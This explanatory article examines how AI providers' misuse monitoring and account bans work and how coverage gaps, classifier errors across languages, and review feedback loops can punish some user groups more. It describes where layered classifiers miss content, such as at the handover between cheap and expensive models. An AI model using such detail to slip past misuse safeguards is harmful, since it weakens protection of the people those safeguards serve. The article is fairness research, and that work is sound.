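# How AI Providers' Misuse Monitoring Can Punish Some Groups of Users More Than Others

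## How an AI provider decides to ban an account

Anyone who opens an account with an AI provider, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) or Anthropic (Claude), accepts terms of service and a usage policy, which forbids things like writing malware, running scams or making sexual images of children. The provider monitors for violations, mostly with software and partly with staff. The software or a reviewer can flag a conversation or an account, which means marking it as a possible violation. If the provider concludes that a user has broken the rules, it can warn them, restrict what the account can do, or ban the account, which means suspending or terminating it.

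Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. Some groups of users may be banned more often than others who behave the same way, for several reasons. Detection software may work less well in Swahili than in English. A company may also monitor one of its products more closely than another, or distrust connections from certain countries. AI companies publish little, so how often this happens is largely unknown. Outsiders have studied the same problem more closely at tax offices, welfare agencies, banks and social networks, which have had it for longer.

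Checking whether account bans are unfair requires knowing how providers decide on them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) publicly describes one such process in fair detail, and OpenAI's report to the European Union covering 2024 gives a comparable outline. Neither document includes the scores or counts at which a flag leads to a ban.

### One account, from sign-up to ban

The checks begin before a user sends their first prompt. Anthropic has defences that block fraudulent account creation, and the index of help articles in its *Safeguards* includes pages on identity verification and age assurance. At this stage the company has no conduct to judge, so it can use only facts about the person and the connection, such as the country the sign-up appears to come from.

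Once the user starts typing, classifiers monitor the conversation. A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, usually by giving each item a score. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that the company has either given special instructions or trained further for the job. Each is designed to detect a single kind of harm, and several can run at once during a conversation. Together they have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which language models handle text), and Anthropic says it wants to limit both the computing power they use and enforcement against harmless content.

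A flag at this point doesn't have to affect the account. If a classifier detects signs that someone may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's system can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that shapes the model's replies. The user may notice only an unusually guarded answer. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops the model from replying.

Anthropic has not described how it divides the work between cheap and expensive classifiers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abuse detection across online platforms, describes the usual compromise. Checking every post with a large model is often too slow and expensive, so small, fast models screen everything and the large one checks only unclear cases, such as those involving sarcasm or cultural nuance. The handover is the weak point of this design,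 because the large model never checks a post that the small model scores as plainly harmless, and may not check one that the small model confidently but wrongly scores as abusive.

Every classifier also depends on labelled examples of what counts as a violation, and these labels are less reliable than one might expect. Kath and colleagues cite work in which human annotators agreed only moderately about subtly toxic statements. Companies increasingly use language models to label examples, and these models have their own biases. In one comparison the survey covers, LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, both tuned on human feedback, marked too much text as abusive, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, tuned only to follow instructions, marked too little. This pattern held across several datasets and prompts. These models are old and the details may not hold for current ones, but the result means that the choice of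 labelling model can change how many people get flagged before anyone has set a policy on the matter.

Images go through a separate check. A hash is a short string computed from a file, so a company can compare an upload's hash against a database of hashes of known child sexual abuse material without anyone looking at the picture. Anthropic does this on its own products. OpenAI runs every image and video uploaded to its consumer services through such a database and through classifiers from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. OpenAI temporarily removes anything the classifiers flag, and a human moderator reviews it. If the moderator finds it illegal, the company deletes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house. If it falls short of the legal bar, OpenAI judges it under its usage policies instead. According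 to OpenAI's child safety report for early 2025, NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them on to law enforcement, sometimes with information about the user, so being wrongly reported is much worse for a user than losing access to a chatbot.

Anthropic has published a breakdown of these reports for January to June 2026, the only enforcement figure it splits by detection method. Of 15,079 reports to NCMEC, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier meant to catch images not yet in any database. Another 193 concerned things like grooming or trafficking, and the remaining 254 are unassigned. Mistakes are more likely to come from the classifier, because it scores new images, while a hash match requires an image that someone has already identified.

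Much misuse can't be seen in a single message, so both companies also track accounts over time. For harmful cyber activity and for computer use, the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic uses a method it calls hierarchical summarization. A model summarizes each interaction, and the system then analyses the summaries together. This can reveal, for example, an automated influence campaign in which no single request looks bad. As of 2024, OpenAI used something closer to a points system. Software tracked each account's violations and automatically sent warnings of possible termination. For repeated misuse, the company could cut off one service or close the whole account. An error rate that seems tolerable for one conversation adds up over an account's history, since a heavy user whose language or subject keeps triggering the classifier accumulates recorded violations faster than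 an occasional user.

Some bans start with investigators. Anthropic's threat intelligence staff look for unusual spikes in account activity, compare what they find with outside data, and follow the forums and messaging platforms where criminals gather. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas, including cyber attacks and weapons development. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse", so they are weak evidence about the ordinary banned user. Complaints from other users and outside bodies also lead to reviews.

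It is unclear how often a person reviews a ban. In 2024, OpenAI said that violations that can lead to termination were typically identified through manual review by trained agents, whose work internal experts check. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) is less definite, stating that staff "may review flagged content". Anthropic describes a combination of automated systems and human review, but does not state which bans a person has to approve. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in 181 days come to about 63,000 a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take 380,000 hours, or roughly 380 people working full time for the half-year. That is possible for a company of Anthropic's size, but it seems more likely that software handled most of the bans from start to finish.

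The sanction then depends on what the company thinks it has found. OpenAI considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. It can ban a user immediately for uploading child abuse material, but it usually gives warnings first for less serious violations. Anthropic's sanctions range from a warning to termination. Users on its consumer plans who are banned under the usage policy can still log in to export their data, and they can appeal to the Safeguards team, which also writes the policy and builds the classifiers.

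### Three grounds for a ban

Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives three reasons the company may ban someone: repeated violations of the usage policy, violations of the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location. Each reason involves a different kind of evidence and a different kind of mistake.

A usage policy ban is based on what the user asked the model to do. The evidence is text, images or a pattern of requests, and the typical mistake is misreading it, for example when a novelist writes a murder scene or a security researcher writes test code.

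Bans for breach of terms cover fraud and many other violations. The evidence is often how someone created and used the account, and the content of the conversations may hardly matter. For example, a spammer who registers ten thousand accounts with a script has broken the rules before sending any messages. The typical mistake is to treat unusual but honest behavior as fraud.

Businesses can break the terms too, and it is less clear what happens when they do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports, from the company's stock-market filing, that these customers violated its usage policies or commercial terms. Their share of Anthropic's $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026 comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic added that stricter enforcement might affect future revenue. The figure includes both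 customers the company had already banned and any it had not, but it suggests that finding a violation and acting on it are separate decisions, at least for large customers.

Location bans depend on where a user is or who controls the company they work for. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks as the reasons for the exclusion, and names China as an adversarial nation whose companies had kept getting access, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. A banned user may have used Claude only for ordinary office work. The typical mistake is to get the user's country wrong.

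When one group is banned more often than another, it matters which of these grounds led to the bans. Suppose residents of an unsupported country lose their accounts a hundred times as often as other users. If they were in that country when they used the service, the monitoring worked as designed, and any objection should be to the rule. If many were elsewhere at the time, the monitoring is at fault.

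### Rates that describe a monitoring system

Arguments about unfair bans go wrong when people use "accuracy" or "error rate" for several different quantities, so the table gives each quantity its own term. The examples all use one invented group of 10,000 accounts, of which 100 break the rules. The provider examines a random half of the group, which contains 50 violators and 4,950 innocent accounts. Its classifier flags 40 of the violators and 99 of the innocent accounts.

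| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Share of a group's accounts that really break the rules | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
| Coverage | Share of a group's accounts or conversations that monitoring examines at all | 5,000 of 10,000, or 50% |
| Catch rate (recall) | Share of examined violators that the system flags | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| False-flag rate (false positive rate) | Share of examined innocent accounts that the system flags | 99 of 4,950, or 2% |
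| Hit rate (precision) | Share of flagged or banned accounts that really broke the rules | 40 of 139, or 29% |
| Threshold | Classifier score above which the system flags | It flags anything that scores over 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Skew | Difference between groups in flags or bans that differences in conduct do not explain | A second group of the same size, also with 100 violators, gets 278 flags because the provider examines all of it |

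This classifier correctly classifies 98% of innocent accounts and 80% of violators, yet seven in ten of its flags fall on innocent accounts. Innocent accounts outnumber violators 99 to 1, so 2% of the innocent accounts is more than 80% of the violators. Human review exists partly to correct this. A reviewer who clears most of the wrongly flagged accounts raises the hit rate for bans, though the hit rate for flags stays the same.

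Raising the threshold also helps, but the system misses more violators. If a stricter setting halves the false-flag rate to 1% and cuts the catch rate to 60%, the system flags about 50 innocent accounts and 30 violators. The share of flagged accounts that are violators rises to about 38%, but the number of examined violators who go unnoticed doubles from 10 to 20. The right setting depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a wrongful flag, so it makes sense for a company to set different thresholds for bomb-making and spam.

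An account can be examined at one stage but not the next. For example, a classifier may score every message a user sends while no human looks at any of them. So when describing coverage, it helps to specify whether software or a person is doing the examining.

Providers rarely publish any of these rates. The written part of OpenAI's EU report for 2024 includes a legally required section on accuracy and the possible rate of error. The section describes how the company trains reviewers and reports a 42% improvement in a new version of its moderation model on one internal measure, but it gives no false-flag rate or hit rate for terminated accounts.

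### The totals Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a page the company updates about twice a year, lists the number of accounts it bans. The February 2025 edition gives the total for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), the August 2025 edition for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and the January 2026 edition for late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The latest count is in the July 2026 edition.

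| Period | Banned accounts | Reported to NCMEC | Policies that Anthropic names as the basis for enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 421 | Usage Policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 613 | Usage Policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 5,005 | Usage Policy, consumer and commercial terms, Supported Region Policy |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 15,079 | Usage Policy, consumer and commercial terms, Supported Region Policy |

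(The NCMEC column counts pieces of content up to the end of 2025 and reports after that, so the last step in it is not quite like for like.)

The last ban figure is nearly eight times the one before, and Anthropic gives no reason for the jump. Several are possible.

One possible explanation for the rise in bans is growth. Anthropic's revenue also rose about eightfold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes. But revenue is a poor measure of the number of accounts, especially free ones, and growth cannot explain why the ban total fell by more than a third in early 2025.

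A wider set of rules can't explain the jump in bans, but stricter enforcement of the same rules could. Until August 2025 the hub presented bans as enforcement of the usage policy, and from January 2026 it named the terms and the region policy as well. Anthropic may have been banning people on those grounds all along and only later written it down. Either way, the new wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans that came before the jump.

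Better detection might have contributed. In August 2025 the hub mentioned only hash matching for child abuse images. By January 2026 it also mentioned classifiers, and reports to NCMEC rose steeply over the same period. But even if each of the 15,079 reports had led to a different person being banned, those bans would make up only about 0.13% of the total.

The last possible explanation for the increase is bulk registration, and it could be the largest. The total counts accounts, and one operator with a script can open an enormous number of them. If, for illustration, 95% of the 11.4 million banned accounts were fakes of this kind, the remaining 570,000 would be fewer than Anthropic banned in any earlier half-year on record, and bans of ordinary users would have fallen. Nothing Anthropic has published rules out a share that high, or one as low as 10%.

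The count can also mislead in the other direction. According to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post on the developer site dev.to, recent reports show that an entire company can lose access to Claude. One decision may then shut out hundreds of people, and it is unclear whether the hub would record it as one ban or hundreds.

Apart from how many users appealed and how many won, the hub gives no detail about the bans. It combines bans for fraud, malware and location into one total, which it doesn't break down by country, language, product, or free and paying users. It also omits the total number of accounts, so outsiders can't calculate even an overall ban rate. This makes the data almost useless for checking whether bans affect some groups more than others. A reader can't tell whether Claude's users in Lagos lose their accounts more often than its users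 in London, and would need the violation rate in both cities before calling a difference unfair.

### What other companies publish

OpenAI does not publish a comparable total on its main transparency pages. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives counts of government requests for user data and of child safety reports, including 126,597 reports sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. That is more than eight times Anthropic's number, but it is not a count of people, since OpenAI may file several reports on the same user or piece of content.

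OpenAI does release more detail for Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires online services to report on how they moderate content. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the accompanying spreadsheets, which sort OpenAI's actions by type of violation, method of detection and type of restriction. Anthropic's hub lacks this breakdown. The figures cover only users in the EU, and one piece of content can produce several actions. OpenAI also files warnings under suspension of service, so the suspension total is not a count of bans, because it includes people who received only a warning.

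Anthropic reports under the same law, but its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features within the law's scope, from May to December 2025. The overview mentions action against violating accounts but gives no number.

Google says its reports under the act cover Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, and the tables in its *EU DSA Report* for early 2025 have columns for the same five services. The reports leave out Gemini, Google's AI assistant, so they contain no count of Gemini bans. Microsoft files for Bing, its search engine. It is unclear whether Microsoft or Meta publishes a ban count for its own assistant, Copilot or Meta AI.

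## How uneven monitoring produces uneven punishment when conduct is equal

Two groups of users can break the rules equally often and still lose their accounts at very different rates. The number of flags a group should expect depends on its size (N), on coverage and on how well the classifier reads its members:

Expected flags = N × coverage × (violation rate × catch rate + (1 − violation rate) × false-flag rate)

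Suppose group A has 1,000,000 accounts, 1% of which break the rules. The provider examines 80% of the accounts, including 8,000 violators and 792,000 innocent accounts. It flags 90% of the violators it examines (7,200) and 0.5% of the innocent accounts (3,960), for a total of 11,160 flags, of which 64.5% are correct.

Group B is the same size and behaves the same way. The table shows what happens if the provider examines fewer of B's accounts, and what happens if it examines the same number but its classifier misreads B's members twice as often.

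| Group | Coverage | False-flag rate | Violators flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | All flags | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.5% | 7,200 | 3,960 | 11,160 | 64.5% |
| B, examined less | 20% | 0.5% | 1,800 | 990 | 2,790 | 64.5% |
| B, misread more | 80% | 1% | 7,200 | 7,920 | 15,120 | 47.6% |

When the provider examines less of B than of A, A gets four times as many flags for the same conduct, yet the hit rate is 64.5% in both groups. In the formula, coverage multiplies correct and wrong flags equally, so it cancels out of the hit rate. A provider that checked only its hit rates would miss the gap, which appears only in shares of the whole group. For example, 0.4% of A's innocent accounts are flagged, compared with 0.1% of B's.

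Doubling the false-flag rate lowers the hit rate to 47.6%, but flag totals can hide the higher error rate. If the provider examined 59% of the misread group, it would produce about 11,150 flags, almost exactly A's number. About 5,800 of them would fall on innocent accounts, compared with 3,960 in A.

Careful human review fixes the misreading but not the uneven examination. Suppose reviewers check every flag and never make a mistake. The misread group ends up with 7,200 bans, the same as A, although thousands of its innocent members have had a stranger look through their accounts. B, which the provider examines less, ends up with 1,800. All of these bans are deserved, but a scammer in A is still four times as likely to be banned as a scammer in B. A's scammers may not have much of a complaint, but more of B's scammers can keep defrauding people.

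All this assumes that the examined accounts are a fair sample of each group. Real monitoring often starts with the accounts that look most suspicious. Examining more accounts then brings in less suspicious ones and lowers the hit rate, so a heavily examined group may have a lower hit rate than other groups. The outcome test for bias relies on this effect.

### How the records come to justify the split

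A gap in coverage can start by accident and then last, because a provider learns mostly about the accounts it has reviewed. Suppose a provider can review 1,000 accounts a month and starts with 600 from group A and 400 from group B, perhaps because the first complaints happened to concern A. If 5% of accounts in each group break the rules, reviewers find 30 violators in A and 20 in B.

The provider now divides the next month's reviews in proportion to the violators it found in each group. A had 60% of them, so A gets 600 reviews again. After a year the records list 360 violators in A and 240 in B, and A looks like the source of most of the misuse. The records are accurate, but the number of violators found doesn't measure conduct when the provider reviewed one group more than the other. Dividing that number by the number of reviews would reveal the mistake, since the rate is 5% for both groups.

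Other ways of allocating reviews are worse. If the provider sent every review to the group with the most finds, B would get none from the second month on, and no later evidence could correct the mistake. Training a classifier on past confirmed violations can have a similar effect without anyone allocating reviews, because the classifier will have seen many examples from the group that reviewers watched and few from the other. It is unclear whether any AI provider has a loop like this, and the best evidence on how such loops work comes from policing.

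### Feedback in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in the map square where it occurred.

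To estimate drug crime without police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use varied little across Oakland, but two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the places outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for each day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about equal.

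So far this only carries an old bias forward. To test whether a feedback loop could also arise, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data used for later days. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted squares then grew larger than it was without those additions. They concluded that such software was "predicting future policing, not future crime". Because they assumed the 20% figure, the result shows that a loop can arise, but not how strong it would be in a real city.

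*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a model simple enough to solve exactly. One officer covers two areas and visits one each day, chosen at random with odds weighted by the number of crimes found in each area so far. On each visit the officer finds crime at the area's true rate, so the model includes no prejudice or bad record-keeping. This is a Pólya urn, in which each visit corresponds to drawing a red or black ball, putting it back and, if the visit turned up a crime, adding another of the same colour.

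If crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run split of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, including one where the officer spends nine days in ten in the same area. With 30 red and 20 black balls, matching the finds from the first month of the review example, the final share for red averages 60% and is usually within about seven percentage points of that. The split does not tend to move back towards even, however long the process runs.

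Unequal crime rates lead to a more extreme result. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to allocate patrols in proportion to crime, so areas with crime rates of 10% and 11% should get about 48% and 52% of patrols. But in their model, the 11% area eventually gets all of them, whatever the starting counts. The review example shows how this could happen to a provider. Suppose 10% of A's accounts and 11% of B's break the rules, A starts with 600 of the 1,000 reviews, and the provider splits each month's reviews in proportion to the violations it found in each group the month before. The ratio of B's reviews to A's then grows by a tenth each month, and on average B gets 634 reviews after ten months and 987 after fifty. So a provider could correctly conclude that B breaks the rules slightly more often and still give B far more scrutiny than the difference justifies.

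Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because the reports don't depend on where the officer went. If reports and discoveries get equal weight and both track the true rates, the formula in Ensign and colleagues gives the 10% area about 46% of patrols, close to the 48% it should have. Complaints from other users and outside tips could do the same for an AI provider if they come in evenly across groups.

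Ensign and colleagues propose that if the officer goes to one area 90% of the time and the other 10%, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes found in the first and 10% of those found in the second. In the review example, the provider would drop 60% of A's 30 finds and 40% of B's 20, leaving 12 each. Weighting each find by the inverse of coverage has the same effect. Ensign and colleagues also simulated a year of PredPol's algorithm 300 times on pairs of Oakland areas. Without the correction, the share of patrols swung widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level, whereas with the correction it fluctuated around that level.

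To make the correction, a provider must record how many accounts it examined and how many violators it found in each group, and must keep examining some accounts in every group. The violator counts must also reflect users' actual conduct, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail otherwise. In the table above, B's misread accounts draw 18.9 flags per thousand examined and A's draw 14. A provider that counted every flag as a violator would still send B about 58% of its reviews, even if it corrected perfectly for differences in how many accounts it examined in each group.

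### Objections and later tests

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) sets out the two main objections from PredPol's defenders. PredPol said that its predictions used neither drug offences nor arrests. Defenders also objected that critics had assumed more patrols mean more recorded crime, when the point of patrols is to deter it. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, also noted that the Oakland study ran the company's published algorithm and did not examine the predictions police received.

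Lum answered some of this in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data included reports that never led to an arrest, and she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare it with health surveys. She also argued that the feedback loop doesn't depend on their map of drug use being right, because targeted patrols that find extra crime will make even perfectly representative data unrepresentative.

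Akpinar and colleagues found in a simulation that relying on victims' reports doesn't solve the problem. They simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents, which measured the share of people in each district who had been victims and the share of victims who had told the police. Between 13% and 33% of victims had reported, depending on the district. A model similar to PredPol's then picked 50 hot spots a day. Usaquén had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting, and the model predicted only 20.4% as many hot spots there as there really were. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it predicted 126.1% as many. Rescaling the predictions by each district's reporting rate brought most district totals closer to the truth but often picked the wrong squares within a district. Relying on complaints can likewise skew an AI provider's monitoring, for example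 if users who don't speak English rarely use an English-language complaint form.

Evidence from real patrols is more mixed. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers were randomly given a map made by either an algorithm or a human analyst. Each ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of map. This is reassuring about switching from analysts to software, but it can't rule out a bias that both share, as the researchers acknowledge. The algorithm also used only reported burglaries and car crimes, where officers have little control over what enters the data. Brantingham and colleagues thought that "pessimism may be warranted" for arrests and for offences that police can choose whether to pursue. Much AI misuse is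 more like those offences, since it enters a provider's records only if the provider's own monitoring finds it.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2023) studies PredPol in another large, unnamed American jurisdiction. In November 2019 the police there added two kinds of burglary to the data behind their maps. PredPol kept generating the old predictions, so Jabri could compare places that officers were told to patrol with places that the old maps would have included but that officers were no longer shown. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per thousand boxes on the map. Weaker evidence suggests that they also increased recorded traffic incidents, and the effects on arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crime were worse for Black people than for white people. The feedback loop therefore corrects itself for offences that scrutiny deters, because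 later finds fall, but grows for offences where scrutiny mainly uncovers violations that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Researchers disagree about how much of the bias in predictive policing comes from the data. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, placed simulated crimes at random on a grid and still got a biased feedback loop, which they blamed on the choice of model. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, doubt this explanation because no hot spots formed when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback, and because sending officers only to the ten top-ranked places could itself have created the hot spots.

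Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crimes are densest. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol was fairer on average, but its bias tended to grow faster. Its patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but towards White ones in most settings when it used all crimes. Unlike in the simpler urn model, the bias sometimes shrank for a while and could then grow again. The simulation treats recorded crime as all the crime there is and leaves out deterrence, so it is weak evidence about actual policing in Baltimore. But it suggests that one can't assume in advance which group a provider's feedback loop would hurt, or that replacing the software with simple counts would remove the loop.

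### Rival standards of fairness

People who call a monitoring system unfair can mean different things. Some want the provider to ban the same share of each group (equal ban rates). Others want it to flag the same share of innocent users in each group (equal false-flag rates), or to catch the same share of violators (equal catch rates). It is also reasonable to want flags to be correct equally often in each group (equal hit rates).

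As long as two groups behave the same way, a provider can satisfy all of these at once by giving them the same coverage and the same error rates. The standards conflict when violation rates differ. This became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, using an identity that in the terms used here reads:

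False-flag rate = (violation rate ÷ (1 − violation rate)) × ((1 − hit rate) ÷ hit rate) × catch rate

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If two groups have the same hit rate but different violation rates, their false-flag rates or catch rates must also differ.

Suppose 1% of group A's accounts and 2% of group B's break the rules. The provider examines every account, with a catch rate of 90% and a false-flag rate of 0.5% in both groups. The hit rate, meaning the share of flagged accounts that broke the rules, is then 64.5% in A and 78.6% in B. To lower B's hit rate to A's without changing the catch rate, the provider would have to roughly double B's false-flag rate to 1%, which would punish more innocent people in B. To equalize flag rates while keeping the same false-flag rate in both groups, it would have to cut B's catch rate to about 45%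 and miss more than half of B's violators.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same probability of violation in each group, violators have the same average score in each group, and innocent people have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if the groups have the same violation rate or the scores predict perfectly, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. The result applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the classifier with human judges would not avoid this limit.

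A provider whose groups of users differ in conduct therefore has to choose which error rate to equalize. For bans, the false-flag rate seems the best choice, because the people harmed by false flags have done nothing wrong. But the provider has to count all the innocent accounts in a group, including those it never examined. Otherwise it misses differences caused by uneven monitoring, as when group A's innocent users are flagged four times as often as group B's. Violators are usually rare, so a group's total number of accounts is close to its number of innocent ones. A provider that reviews its flags carefully can therefore estimate the false-flag rate without finding every hidden violator, though mass registration of fake accounts would spoil the estimate.

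The argument for equal catch rates is strongest for the worst harms. If a provider catches 90% of people seeking help with bomb-making in English and 40% in another language, treating innocent users equally doesn't protect the potential victims of the people it misses. But catch rates are the hardest of these figures to measure, because the provider has to estimate how many violators it missed.

Equal hit rates matter to the people who act on flags. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means different things in two groups, decision-makers have an incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group. A reviewer who knows that most flags on Swahili conversations are mistakes may start to dismiss them all, including the real violations. Equal hit rates are the most convenient standard because providers can measure them from the flags they already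 review, but this is also the standard that failed to reveal the fourfold gap in the first example.

Of the four standards, equal ban rates are the hardest to defend as a target. Chouldechova thinks this standard suits hiring or admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime. The same objection applies to account bans, since a country with more scam operations should have more bans. However, it is the only standard outsiders could check from counts of accounts and bans alone, so a large gap is still a good reason to ask the provider for the other three measures.

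## Classifier errors across languages, dialects and topics

The calculations above assumed that a classifier can misclassify one group's messages more often than another's. Researchers have measured such differences mainly in classifiers that detect hate speech in social media posts and comments. AI providers use classifiers for a different purpose, so these results only partly apply to them.

### Why a classifier misreads some groups

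Classifiers learn from labelled examples, so they also pick up the labellers' mistakes. The best-known case concerns African American English, the dialect of many Black Americans. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe two early studies. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that text with features of the dialect tended to be labelled toxic in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators used that label significantly less often when the researchers told them a tweet's likely dialect, which suggests that part of the problem was how they read the tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found a bias against the dialect in all five, so the problem was not limited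 to one dataset.

Biased labels can cause both false flags and missed harm. In a 2022 study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on these annotators' labels would flag Black users' ordinary posts and let through abuse aimed at them.

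The choice of training examples also matters. Words like "gay" and "Muslim" come up often in hateful posts, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as warning signs. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) mentions a hate speech dataset in which a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets and 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier trained on it may have learned more about that person's style than about racism.

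Most languages have few training examples of any kind. English has by far the most, while low-resource languages such as Amharic and Haitian Creole have too little text to train a good model. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) cites research showing that the text that does exist is often mislabelled or mistranslated, or comes from narrow sources such as religious writing and Wikipedia. A classifier trained mostly on religious writing has had few examples of the slang people use to joke or make threats.

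Developers often fill the gap with machine-translated English examples. According to Sabadin and colleagues, these make up a large part of the data used to build two recent moderation models, PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard, which covers 119. Translated examples contain the threats and insults that English speakers use, but are unlikely to contain local slurs or harmless local expressions that sound like threats.

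Even with good data, a developer can unintentionally treat users unequally by applying one threshold to every language. Sabadin and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier on harmless messages and found that its typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 58% of the harmless Portuguese messages and missed 25% of the hateful ones. In French, it flagged 42% and missed 54%. The same threshold therefore led to more false flags for Portuguese speakers and less protection for French speakers.

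### A test of five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested the toxicity classifier and four other openly available systems for both false flags and missed harm. They used two public collections of short test messages that native speakers had written or checked. In each language, about 900 messages were harmless but looked like hate speech. Some mentioned a minority, some quoted a hateful remark to object to it, and some contained friendly swearing. About 140 others were implicit hate, meaning demeaning statements without slurs, swearing or open insults.

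The simplest system was a list of offensive words that flagged any message containing one. The last three were guard models, language models trained to judge whether a request to a chatbot is safe. Of the five systems, these are the most similar to what an AI provider would use. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmless messages flagged, then the share of implicit hate missed.

| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, larger | PolyGuard |
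|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 52% / 42% | 41% / 15% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Portuguese | 29% / 75% | 58% / 25% | 44% / 28% | 26% / 12% | 64% / 4% |
| French | 21% / 74% | 42% / 54% | 42% / 25% | 30% / 12% | 63% / 5% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 44% / 52% | 43% / 50% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% / 100% | 58% / 19% | 23% / 72% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

These figures are useful for comparing languages, but they are a poor guide to how often the systems would flag ordinary users, because the harmless messages were deliberately confusing.

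The word list produced its fewest false flags in Hindi because it never matched any of the Hindi messages. Its Hindi entries were in the Devanagari script, but the test messages were in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is. All three guard models also flagged the fewest harmless messages in Hindi, but they missed the most hate there. Anyone who compared languages by false flags alone would have concluded that these systems treated Hindi speakers best.

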